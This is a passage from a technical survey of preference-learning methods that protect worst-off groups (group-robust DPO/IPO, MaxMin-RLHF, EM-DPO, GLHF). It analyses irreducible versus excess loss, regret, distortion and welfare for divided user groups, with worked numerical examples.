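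Ramesh and colleagues call their method Group Robust Preference Optimization. Its initials, GRPO, also stand for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method in which a "group" is a set of responses to the same prompt. A survey titled *RLHF* (2025) avoids the confusion by calling the DPO version GR-DPO. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with probability proportional to its number of preference pairs, and take one of its pairs.
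2. Add the group's name to the prompt, so that the model can answer each group differently, and compute the loss $\ell$ on that pair.
3. Multiply the group's weight $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta \, \ell \, N/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ the total number of pairs and $N_g$ the group's number. Then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
4. Adjust the model to lower the loss on the pair, in proportion to $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

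The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups appearing less often. Because the multiplications accumulate, a group's weight depends on its total loss since training began.

The loss can be the DPO log loss or the squared loss of identity preference optimization (IPO). If a dataset records each comparison once, the winner appears to win every time, and DPO can push the reward gap towards infinity. IPO instead penalizes deviation from a fixed gap. Its loss is $(h-c)^2$, where $c = 1/(2\beta)$ and $h$ is the model's log-probability of the winner minus that of the loser, each measured relative to the starting model.

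This loss also contains an irreducible part. If a share $p$ of the group prefers response 1, and $h$ now measures the model's lean towards response 1, the expected loss is

$$p(h-c)^2+(1-p)(h+c)^2 = \big(h-(2p-1)c\big)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta^2}$$

The first term is the excess loss, and the second depends only on the group. Two votes per comparison are enough to estimate $p(1-p)$ without bias, so a developer who uses IPO can easily obtain a reference loss. Ramesh and colleagues do not subtract a reference loss. With their setting of $\beta = 0.01$, a perfect model would have an IPO loss of 900 on a group that splits 90/10 and 2,400 on a group that splits 60/40.

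### What the weights do to a neglected group

In the two-group example, the model predicts 70% for group A, whose true share is 90%, and correctly predicts 60% for group B. B's log loss is 0.232 nats higher than A's. Suppose the groups have equal amounts of data, the step size is 0.01 and the gap stays constant. The ratio of B's weight to A's then grows on average by a factor of $e^{0.00232}$ per step. After 1,000 steps the ratio is $e^{2.32}$, or about 10, so B has 91% of the weight even though the model's prediction for B is already correct. Because the pairs are sampled at random, the ratio in an actual run would usually be between 7 and 15.

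Ramesh and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 for DPO in their synthetic experiments, which would produce the same ratio in 20 steps. For IPO on real opinions, they used 0.0000005. IPO losses are thousands of times larger than DPO losses, so even with that step size, the gap of 1,500 between the two irreducible IPO losses above would produce a tenfold ratio in about 3,100 steps.

If the model can answer each group separately, the weights mainly slow A's progress. B's choices push B's prediction in both directions, and these pushes cancel on average, while A's choices still push A's prediction towards 90%. After 1,000 steps, the push on A's prediction is 18% as strong as in ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues also prove that if the policy knows the group and has unlimited flexibility, the policy that is best for average reward is also best for the worst-off group. Group weights can therefore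 affect how such a policy trains, but not where it should end up.

But A's progress may stop too early, for example if A needs 2,000 ordinary steps of training. With a constant gap and plain gradient steps, the first 1,000 steps train A as much as about 520 ordinary steps, and all later steps together would add only about 80. The true total is even lower, because A's loss falls as its prediction improves, and this widens the gap.

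The learning-rate schedule can make this worse. In the experiment on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold whenever the worst group's validation loss failed to improve for 4,000 iterations. If that loss has already reached its irreducible level, the schedule slows learning for every group, including those whose loss could still fall.

The weights also raise A's loss directly when the model must make one prediction for both groups, because they pull that prediction to 60%. Ramesh and colleagues offer a compromise that mixes the average loss with the worst-group loss. With equal parts of each, A always keeps at least a quarter of the weight. The shared prediction is then 67.5%, and A's excess loss falls from 0.226 to 0.141 nats while B's rises from zero to 0.012. This helps A without requiring an estimate of a reference loss, but it doesn't identify A as the neglected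 group.

### Synthetic groups without disagreement

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their method on two artificial groups, with eight possible actions and 300 preference pairs, and averaged the results over 20 runs. In one scenario, one group had 20% of the data and the other 80%. In another, the groups had equal amounts of data, but one had to choose between actions that were closer in reward, so harder to tell apart. A third scenario combined both differences. They compared their method with ordinary DPO and IPO, and with versions of these that weight each pair by the inverse of its group's size.

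The group-robust methods had the lowest worst-group loss and the lowest "max reward error" in all three scenarios. Their advantage over weighting by size was small when the groups differed only in size, and larger when they also differed in difficulty.

For each group, the researchers subtract the true reward of the action the model ranks highest from the true reward of the group's best action, then average over situations. The max reward error is the largest of these averages. It is already a worst-case regret, measured in reward instead of log loss. Disagreement within a group can't inflate it, because every group's lowest achievable error is zero.

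The training labels contained no disagreement either, because the action with the higher reward always won. All of the loss was therefore excess loss, so a high loss was a good reason to give a group more weight. If the researchers had drawn the winners from the Bradley-Terry model, the group with closer actions would also have had more disagreement. For example, a reward gap of 0.41 gives a 60/40 split. The experiment would then have shown whether irreducible loss increases a group's weight.

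According to the published formulas, both groups in the main setup have the same reward for every action, so they have the same preferences. The groups differ only in the order of the features that describe an action to the model, which means no single set of parameters suits both.

In a variant, the groups value the same features differently, and the model can't tell the groups apart. When these groups differed in difficulty, group-robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher max reward error, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Group-robust DPO had the lowest max reward error of all the methods, so the group-robust objective does not always increase this error. Still, a method can lower the worst group's loss while increasing the largest regret, even when the labels contain no disagreement.

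### Five countries with one answer each

The test on real opinions used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. They set aside a fifth of this data for validation and testing, and trained Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on the rest. Each prompt began by naming the country whose opinion the model should give.

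The stated goal is to match each country's distribution of answers, but every training pair marks the country's most popular answer as the winner over another answer picked at random. A question that split a country 51/49 is therefore labeled the same way as one on which everyone agreed. Given the country and the question, the winner is certain, so the irreducible loss is zero for every country.

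Disagreement can still affect the results indirectly. When two answers are almost equally popular, it is hard to predict from the question which one is more popular. A country with many such questions may therefore have a higher loss on new questions, even though its labels contain no disagreement.

Averaged over five runs, group-robust IPO lowered the highest loss for any country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries, compared with ordinary IPO. The gains came mainly from groups 2 and 5, which started with the lowest accuracy and received more weight during training. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. In that case, a lack of data probably does not explain their low starting accuracy, since Japan had the most questions and China, which had the fewest, was not among the worst.

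Since both models had the same information, the gains show that ordinary IPO had neglected these two groups by at least as much as their test losses fell. This is good evidence, though the test set had only about 57 questions for Egypt and 71 for Japan. The cause is less certain, because the learning rates also differed: 0.00003 for ordinary IPO and 0.00006 for the group-robust version. Ramesh and colleagues tuned each method separately, which is reasonable for comparing the best version of each but doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

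The experiment can't show that a high loss identifies neglect when people within a group disagree, because the researchers had removed that disagreement from the data. It also can't show how well either model represents opinion in these countries. For example, suppose a model gives the most popular answer a 95% chance in two countries. Its log loss on the processed labels is 0.051 in both. If the real splits are 90/10 and 55/45, its excess loss on people's actual answers is 0.021 in the first country and 0.688 in the second.

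### Re-scoring the models with the answer shares

GlobalOpinionQA still contains the shares that the processing discarded, so a re-analysis needs no new survey. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) quote a question from the dataset about using the army against drug traffickers, which 84% of Mexicans supported and 13% opposed, while 3% gave no opinion. The re-analysis could go as follows:

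1. For each pair of answers, with shares $s_a$ and $s_b$ in a country, compute $p = s_a/(s_a+s_b)$. For "support" against "oppose" in Mexico, this is 84/97, or 87%.
2. Average the entropy of these shares over the country's test pairs to get its irreducible log loss. For the Mexican pair it is 0.394 nats. For IPO, average $p(1-p)/\beta^2$ instead.
3. Compute each trained model's expected loss on the same shares and subtract the irreducible loss.
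4. Repeat the comparison using only questions that every country answered, so that the choice of topics doesn't cause the differences.

Having too few votes is hardly a problem here, because the estimated entropy for a question with 1,000 respondents is only about 0.0005 nats too low.

This would show which countries' opinions the published models misrepresent, but it would not fairly test the weighting method. A model that learned only from winning answers will probably be too confident about every divided question, whatever group weights it was trained with. A fair test requires training new models on answers drawn in proportion to the shares. The original method chose the right groups if groups 2 and 5 also have the highest excess loss in that test, but it chose them on the wrong basis if only their irreducible loss is highest.

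### The lowest reward instead of the highest loss

MaxMin-RLHF also protects the worst-off group, but it uses reward to measure how well off each group is. Chakraborty and colleagues infer each user's group instead of assuming that the developer knows it. They start with several reward models, assign each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, retrain each model on its assigned users, and repeat. They then train a language model by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the model to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

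In a small experiment with GPT-2, one group supplied 80% of the preference data and favored film reviews with positive sentiment, while the other supplied 20% and favored short reviews. A model trained with a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. Both preferences were easy to satisfy together because each group was nearly indifferent to the trait the other favored.

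The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and GPT-4 in the role of users with contrasting tastes. The procedure sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, for three pairs of user groups:

| Users | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
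|---|---|---|---|
| P1, majority | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| P1, minority | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| P2, majority | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| P2, minority | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| P3, majority | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| P3, minority | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

(In the 1:1 data neither group is a majority, and the labels only mark which group shrinks in the 10:1 data.)

MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for the minority is 10 to 15 points higher than that of a single reward model trained on unbalanced data. But its reward models apparently learned from an even mix of users, so the fairer comparison is with the single reward model trained on balanced data (the 1:1 column). That advantage is 1 to 8 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points because there were only 50 test prompts. MaxMin-RLHF does better in all six rows, which suggests a real but modest benefit.

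Expected reward doesn't include the entropy of people's choices, so MaxMin-RLHF doesn't confuse disagreement with neglect in the way group DRO does. However, preference data determine only differences between rewards for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards therefore leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but it can change which group has the lowest reward.

Suppose 90% of group A prefer response 1 and 60% of group B prefer response 2. The gap between the two responses' rewards is then 2.20 for group A and 0.41 for group B. If each group's less popular response has a reward of zero, maximizing the lowest expected group reward gives response 1 in 16% of cases, ignoring the penalty. If each group's two rewards average zero, the same rule gives response 1 in 50% of cases, although both versions fit the data equally well. Minimizing the largest group regret gives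 response 1 in 84% of cases under either version, because any constant added to both of a group's rewards cancels.

Chakraborty and colleagues report neither irreducible nor excess loss. Their data would also be poorly suited to distinguishing the two, because all simulated users in a group follow the same instructions, so only GPT-4's inconsistency could make them disagree with each other.

### Regret over inferred groups

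Chidambaram and colleagues use regret for the final step. Their method, EM-DPO, also infers groups from users' choices, but gives each user a probability of belonging to each type instead of a fixed assignment. It trains one language model for each type, weighting every user's choices by that probability, and repeats until the types settle. A second algorithm then trains a single model $\pi$ to keep the largest regret low, where the regret of type $k$ is

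$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

Here $\pi_k^*$ is the type's own model and $r_k$ is its reward. The algorithm gives more weight to types with high regret and counts negative regret as zero. A divided type is not at a disadvantage merely because its choices are hard to predict, since the same division affects its own model. Of the methods tested on preference data, this is the closest to calibrated DRO, although it subtracts from a reward rather than a preference loss.

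The training data preserve disagreement too. Chidambaram and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 users, each answering 32 questions. For example, a simulated Mexican user supports using the army with probability 84%. The rejected answer to each question is a random alternative. However, each answer is drawn independently from the country's distribution of answers, so the simulated users have no lasting opinions beyond what their nationality implies.

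The single model trained to minimize the largest regret had a worst-case regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the types' models at random. The type with the 1.73 regret was the one that Chidambaram and colleagues identify with Mexico.

Ordinary DPO had higher regret for Mexico than for the other three countries, yet by other measures it hardly neglected Mexican users. It correctly predicted 75.4% of their choices, while a model trained only on users known to be Mexican predicted 73.8%. The two models' average reward margins between chosen and rejected answers were also close, at 1.19 and 1.23. The regret figure may be too high because EM-DPO calculates regret from the rewards of its own inferred models. EM-DPO's margin for Mexico was 1.56, so it may have exaggerated how strongly Mexicans prefer one answer to another.

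The accuracies reflect both disagreement and neglect. Models trained on users of known nationality reached 70.3% for Britain and 77.9% for Pakistan. British opinion may be more divided on these questions. The answer shares would show whether it is, but Chidambaram and colleagues don't report the best achievable accuracy. They also don't compare their method with group DRO or MaxMin-RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show what subtracting each type's own reward contributes.

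Their theory shows that if each user makes only one choice between two responses, no amount of data can distinguish two equal-sized groups with opposite preferences from users who don't care. One choice per user among three responses can reveal the groups if rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the responses vary enough and choices follow a multi-option version of Bradley-Terry. Suppose the three responses are short, medium and long, and each group's reward rises by 2.2 with every step towards its preferred extreme. The medium response then gets only 10% of the choices, whereas indifferent users would choose it a third of the time.

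In a test with three artificial personality types, two of them exact opposites, each user made a single choice. For the opposed types, accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% when users chose between two options, and 58.4% for both types when they chose among three. Models trained on a large amount of data with known types reached 76.0% and 77.3%. The third option helped, but didn't come close to replacing knowledge of each user's type. Minimizing worst-case regret also helped less here, reducing it from 4.14 under ordinary DPO to 3.44.

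### Regret when the reward is uncertain

A method can minimize worst-case regret without protecting any group. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead address the problem that a language model trained too long on a learned reward can get ever higher scores while its answers get worse. They consider every set of rewards within a distance $\delta$ of the learned one and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same rewards.

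Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the learned reward favors response 1 by 2.20, and the rewards for the two responses may be off by up to $\delta = 4$ in total. Standard DRO, which maximizes the worst-case reward, ignores the learned ranking and gives each response half the time. Minimizing worst-case regret gives response 1 in 78% of cases. That share falls towards 50% as $\delta$ grows, and it is 100% when $\delta$ is below 2.20.

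Wang and colleagues measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model. Their method reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for Group Relative Policy Optimization, 1.20 for PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm), and 0.79 for standard DRO. Optimizing for worst-case regret was therefore far less cautious than optimizing for worst-case reward, much as in the theory for groups.

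But this result doesn't show which group a model neglects. The objective depends only on the average reward across users. If half of them love a response and the other half hate it just as much, the method treats it like a response that leaves everyone indifferent.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to subtract a group's reference loss during preference training. Konti and colleagues do subtract each group's reference loss, but their data are medical. Recent papers on group-robust preference training, including *TPO*, *FinRegQA-EU* (2026, on financial regulation questions) and *FairPO* (2025, on multi-label classification), still use the raw loss of the worst group. Other robust methods protect against different kinds of uncertainty. *DRO-REBEL* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) guards against shifts in the distribution of preference data, and *Lightweight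 Robust Direct Preference Optimization* adjusts each comparison separately, most strongly when the estimated preference is close to 50/50.

Existing methods and data provide most of what such an experiment needs. A developer could put the country's name in the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues did, and draw answers from the poll shares, as Chidambaram and colleagues did. They would then train models on the average loss, the worst-group loss, and the worst-group loss minus a reference, tuning all three equally. Finally, they would compare each country's excess loss on new questions.

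The set of countries should include one whose people mostly agree on the questions and one whose people are evenly split, so that the irreducible losses differ clearly. The model should also have to learn something difficult about the first country. If every country is equally easy to learn, all three objectives may reach nearly the same result, and the experiment would not show whether the weights had gone to the wrong group.

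## Welfare analysis: when a divided group is still underserved

Even if calibrated DRO brought every group's excess loss to zero, some users could still get answers they don't want. Preference loss measures how well a model predicts choices. But a deployed model has to give an answer, and when the members of a group want different things, no single answer will suit all of them.

### Equal losses, unequal welfare

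Suppose each person assigns each response a utility from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal). A group's welfare is the average utility its members get from the answers they receive. People choose between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, so someone with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ picks response 1 with probability $\sigma(b(u_1-u_2))$, where a larger $b$ means choices follow utilities more closely. The table uses $b=2$, so a person who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 88% of the time.

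| Group | Irreducible loss | Welfare under the best single policy | Welfare if each member gets their favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone values only response 1 | 0.365 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% value only response 1, 10% only response 2 | 0.494 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Half value only response 1, half only response 2 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everyone finds both responses ideal | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone finds both responses useless | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

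In each of the last three groups, choices split evenly and a model that predicts 50% has no excess loss, but the groups' situations are very different. In the third group, every policy that treats members alike yields half the possible welfare, whatever mix of responses it gives. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this case to show that a policy given each person's type can double the group's welfare. The fourth group loses nothing, and the fifth needs better responses because no way of choosing between the two available ones would help.

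Repeated choices by the same people would distinguish the third group from the others. Distinguishing the fourth group from the fifth requires ratings, or a question about whether each response is acceptable, because comparisons don't measure the level of utility.

### What pooled comparisons end up maximizing

A model can also predict a group's preferences perfectly and still favor the wrong answer for the group as a whole. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users gain 0.1 in utility if the answer omits the grant, and the other 20% gain 0.9 if the answer mentions it. Mentioning it gives a higher average utility, 0.18 compared with 0.08. Yet if everyone chooses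 the response they prefer, omission wins 80% of comparisons. A reward model that predicts this 80% has no excess loss, but it ranks the answer with lower average utility first.

With more than two responses, the learned reward ranks them by Borda count, the share of comparisons a response wins against a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* by showing that, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, and a response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any reward.

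Borda count agrees with average utility if the hidden differences between people affect all responses in the same way, as random inattention might. The two can disagree when a hidden factor matters much more for some responses than for others, as family income does for the grant. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many it gets.

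Compromise answers often benefit. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. The table gives the reward each type gets:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative, because A and C both prefer it to short, and B and C both prefer it to long. A Bradley-Terry model can match these win rates exactly, so it ranks medium first with no excess loss. The learned reward gap is only 0.013, which hardly matters if the language model stays close to its starting point, but Halpern and colleagues point out that stronger optimization magnifies such gaps.

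The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys and varied how often each answer option appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions and the top answer changed for 136, although nobody's preferences had changed.

Developers can look for hidden context by predicting a spread of rewards for each response. *Distributional Preference Learning* then computes $r^2$, the share of the variation in rewards that the responses explain. It tested the measure on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. A low value is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish harm, because the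 paper also counts random inconsistency as hidden context.

### How much welfare comparisons can hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of failure by distortion: the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the learned policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

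$$D(b)=\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{b}+1}{e^{b}-1}$$

| $b$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Share of achievable welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 20% |

More reliable choices give a worse guarantee, because when people nearly always pick what they prefer, their choices show which response they prefer but little about how strongly. At $b=4$, for example, suppose 17% of a group value response 1 at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 83% value response 1 at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority chooses response 1 in 98% of cases and the majority in 40%, which averages to 50% across the group. Every comparison is therefore split evenly, although response 1 gives twice as much average utility as any other. If there are many other responses,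 no method can find response 1 from these comparisons.

Nash learning from human feedback has the best guarantee on distortion. It uses no reward model and instead computes a lottery, a fixed set of probabilities for the responses, chosen so that no other lottery beats it in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO can have about twice that distortion or more when $b$ is large, and that it can grow exponentially with $b$ when the model must stay close to its starting point. These are worst cases over all possible populations. Brodkey and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Oko and colleagues that clipping the learned rewards keeps RLHF's distortion proportional to $b$ under one way of sampling the comparisons.

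### A guarantee for every group

A good average can leave particular groups badly served, so Brodkey and colleagues ask for low distortion in every group at once. Each group's benchmark is the best single lottery for that group. With separate groups, a developer could run Nash learning on each. But a user can be over 45, a woman and a parent, and six overlapping groups can form up to 64 combinations, many with few members. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), avoids dividing the data this way:

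1. Every group keeps its own lottery and a weight.
2. When a user arrives, the method mixes the lotteries of all the groups that the user belongs to, according to their weights.
3. The user compares a response drawn from this mixture with another picked at random from the rest.
4. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery towards responses that do well, and gains weight if its lottery appears to beat the mixture.
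5. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

With enough data, no fixed lottery beats this policy by a noticeable margin in any group, and the distortion in each group is at most about $D(b)$. The amount of data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. For six groups and four responses, by the formulas, we need about 190,000 users from a group to guarantee with 95% confidence that no lottery beats the policy by more than 10 percentage points in that group.

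The developer should include the whole population as one of the groups. Brodkey and colleagues construct a case with three equally common kinds of user, all of whom want response A. The first group contains kinds 1 and 2, and the second contains kinds 2 and 3. A policy that gives A only to kind 2 serves half of each group, for a distortion of 2, but only a third of the population, for a distortion of 3.

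A stronger guarantee applies to groups whose members agree. Let $W^*$ be a group's welfare under its best allowed lottery. The residual is the welfare the group would have if each member got their favorite response, minus $W^*$. One part of it comes from disagreement within the group. The rest is the cost of keeping the model close to its starting point. Apart from sampling error, the policy's welfare $W$ satisfies

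$$W \;\ge\; W^* - \big(D(b)-1\big)\times \text{residual}$$

If all members share a favorite and the model may always give it, the residual is zero and the group gets its full benchmark. The group in the first table that splits 90/10 has a residual of 0.1, so at $b=2$ its welfare is at most 0.031 below its benchmark of 0.9.

The residual also distinguishes between the evenly split groups in that table. It is 0.5 for the two equal camps and zero for the two indifferent groups. Distortion doesn't distinguish between them because its benchmark, like that of excess loss, is a single lottery. A policy that gives the two camps either response has a distortion of exactly 1 but provides only half the possible welfare. A developer who reports distortion or excess loss should therefore report the residual too. Estimating the residual requires utilities, or at least several answers per person.

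### Coffee and blue skies

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They took the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. A second study used ratings of six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, produced these ratings while playing sixteen personas. The table gives the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over many runs:

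| Method | Coffee | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF, using group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF, one lottery for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| No learning, all responses equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-served group got roughly 93% of its benchmark welfare with GLHF and 78% with Nash learning. Picking a coffee at random, with no learning, served the worst group almost as well as GLHF. It did better than either method that learned one lottery for everyone, because those methods raised average welfare but left several subgroups worse off. Random picking did badly in the sky study because a third of its answers were factually wrong.

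These studies are small tests of the idea, and neither involved training a language model. Brodkey and colleagues had explored the coffee data before choosing the groups, and in both studies they deliberately included groups whose tastes differ from the population's, which favors a method that uses group membership. The theorem guarantees nothing when choices follow ratings perfectly, and the samples were far too small for its bounds. In the sky study, they assembled each simulated person from independently shuffled ratings within a persona, so no one has lasting tastes beyond the persona's.

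### What annotator information buys

When a model has no information about a user's group, one policy has to serve everyone. Shirali and colleagues want that policy to maximize average reward across user types, and ask what developers must know about annotators to achieve this.

The goal is out of reach with anonymous choices alone. The next level of information is a link between two choices by the same person, without a name or profile. The pooled share of choices is an average of sigmoids, but DPO models it as the sigmoid of the average reward difference. With linked choices, a developer can estimate how much reward differences vary between people and correct for that variation. In the group where 17% care strongly about response 1, the average reward difference is 0.35 in favor of that response. DPO's formula converts this to a 59% share choosing response 1, while the corrected formula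 gives 53%. The actual share is 50%, so the correction removes about two thirds of the error in this example, though it is still an approximation.

If every type labels every comparison, a developer can find the right policy exactly, but only by discarding most of the data. The probability that all types choose response 1, divided by the probability that all choose response 2, equals $e$ raised to the sum of their reward differences, so a developer can recover the average reward from the unanimous votes. When short summaries are compared with medium ones, the three types agree only 9.4% of the time. They choose short in 73% of those cases, which is the correct direction, whereas the pooled votes favored medium.

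Shirali and colleagues prove that a better loss can't use the other 90.6%. With more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. With ten types that each split evenly, all ten would agree on only one in 512 comparisons.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on simulated users who prefer long, short or mid-length texts. The unanimity method raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the votes on each comparison were redrawn until all three types agreed, and the result doesn't account for the discarded votes. The practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average the predicted rewards, and relabel the data with the average. This uses every vote but requires more training and storage, as well as knowledge of each annotator's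 type.

### Responses to a divided group

Better aggregation can only find the best single policy. Larger gains come from no longer giving everyone the same answer. The three types who want different summaries show the stakes:

| Response | Average reward | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the compromise (medium) | 1 | Evidence that people find it acceptable |
| Give short or long at random | 1.33 | Knowledge of the main camps |
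| Offer all three lengths | 3, minus the effort of reading | Responses that cover the camps |
| Ask which length the user wants | 3, minus the effort of answering | Users who can say what they want |
| Personalize | 3 | Past choices or a profile for each user |
| Split the group by type | 3 | A visible trait that reveals the type |

Asking gives the average user a gain of 1.67 over the best single policy, so it is worthwhile here if the burden of the question is less than that. In an indifferent group, the question would be just as burdensome and bring no gain, even though the two groups could have equal preference losses. A developer should therefore establish that a group is divided before adding a question to every conversation.

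Splitting a group by a trait requires no effort from users, but the trait must predict taste, and demographic labels often predict it poorly. Personalization avoids labels. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that represent each user as a combination of a few shared reward components and estimate that combination from a few of the user's choices. They warn that such systems can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

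A compromise is sometimes the right choice even when everyone's preferences are known. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the first ranks higher under a criterion that multiplies utilities. Medium summaries are a less convincing compromise, because two of the three types give up three quarters of their possible reward. Random sampling gives each camp what it wants some of the time, so it suits repeated uses such as brainstorming better than a single important question.

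### Should the divided group come first?

Members of a divided group may really be the worst off, and it makes little difference to them whether the cause is poor training or disagreement with people who share their label. This is the best argument for giving such a group priority, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people extra weight. Subtracting the group's irreducible loss could keep its members' problem out of the developer's reports.

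But a higher training weight can't solve that problem. Suppose everyone in one group values only response 1 and currently gets it 70% of the time, for a welfare of 0.7. Another group is split equally between people who value only response 1 and people who value only response 2, so its welfare is 0.5. Training can raise the first group's welfare to 1 but can't raise the second's, so it should concentrate on the first. If the developer can instead add a question that reveals each person's camp, the second group gains 0.5 and should get the question first. It therefore makes sense to use excess loss or regret to decide where to focus training, and the residual to decide where to collect more information about users.

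Prioritizing the lowest reward also has the problem seen with MaxMin-RLHF, that choices don't determine the level of each group's rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that if a criterion combines only the types' rewards for the same response, it must be a weighted average to rank responses the same way under every set of rewards that fits the choices. Their result doesn't rule out using the largest regret as the criterion, because regret also depends on each type's best response.

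A group's overall regret can be low even when a camp within it is neglected. If 60% of a group want response 1 and always get it, the group's regret is zero, but the other 40% never get the response they want. With a method like GLHF, a developer can add the suspected camp as another group, provided the model has access to membership and the camp has enough members.

### Where to spend new labels

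Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a developer who can buy human labels for only some comparisons and must use a language model's guesses for the rest. Their method asks which label would most improve the data for the people it represents worst. It gives each person a utility of 1 minus the average squared error of their labels, and treats a purchased label as having no error. The value of buying a label for person $i$ is roughly

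$$s \times w_i \times (U_i+0.5)^{\rho-1}$$

where $s$ is the expected squared error of the current guess, $w_i$ is a priority weight and $U_i$ is the person's current utility. Lower values of $\rho$ favor people whose preferences the data represent poorly. At $\rho=-5$, a label for someone with a utility of 0.75 is worth 2.4 times as much as an equally uncertain label for someone with 0.95.

Ding and colleagues tested this on simulated people with synthetic preferences, giving extra priority to a designated tenth of them. With 20% of the labels, the method achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement in prediction that a full set of true labels would bring. The best-known competing method achieved 50% to 59%.

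The priorities created trade-offs when the method collected labels. With $\rho=1$, doubling the designated tenth's weight raised the quality of its labels by 9 to 10 percentage points but used more than a third of the budget. Labels became less accurate on average and for the worst-represented tenth. After training, the trade-offs nearly vanished. In the two collections where the researchers varied the priorities, each measure of prediction quality for people in the training data differed by at most 0.13 points. Choosing informative comparisons mattered more, gaining at least 0.37 points over choosing at random.

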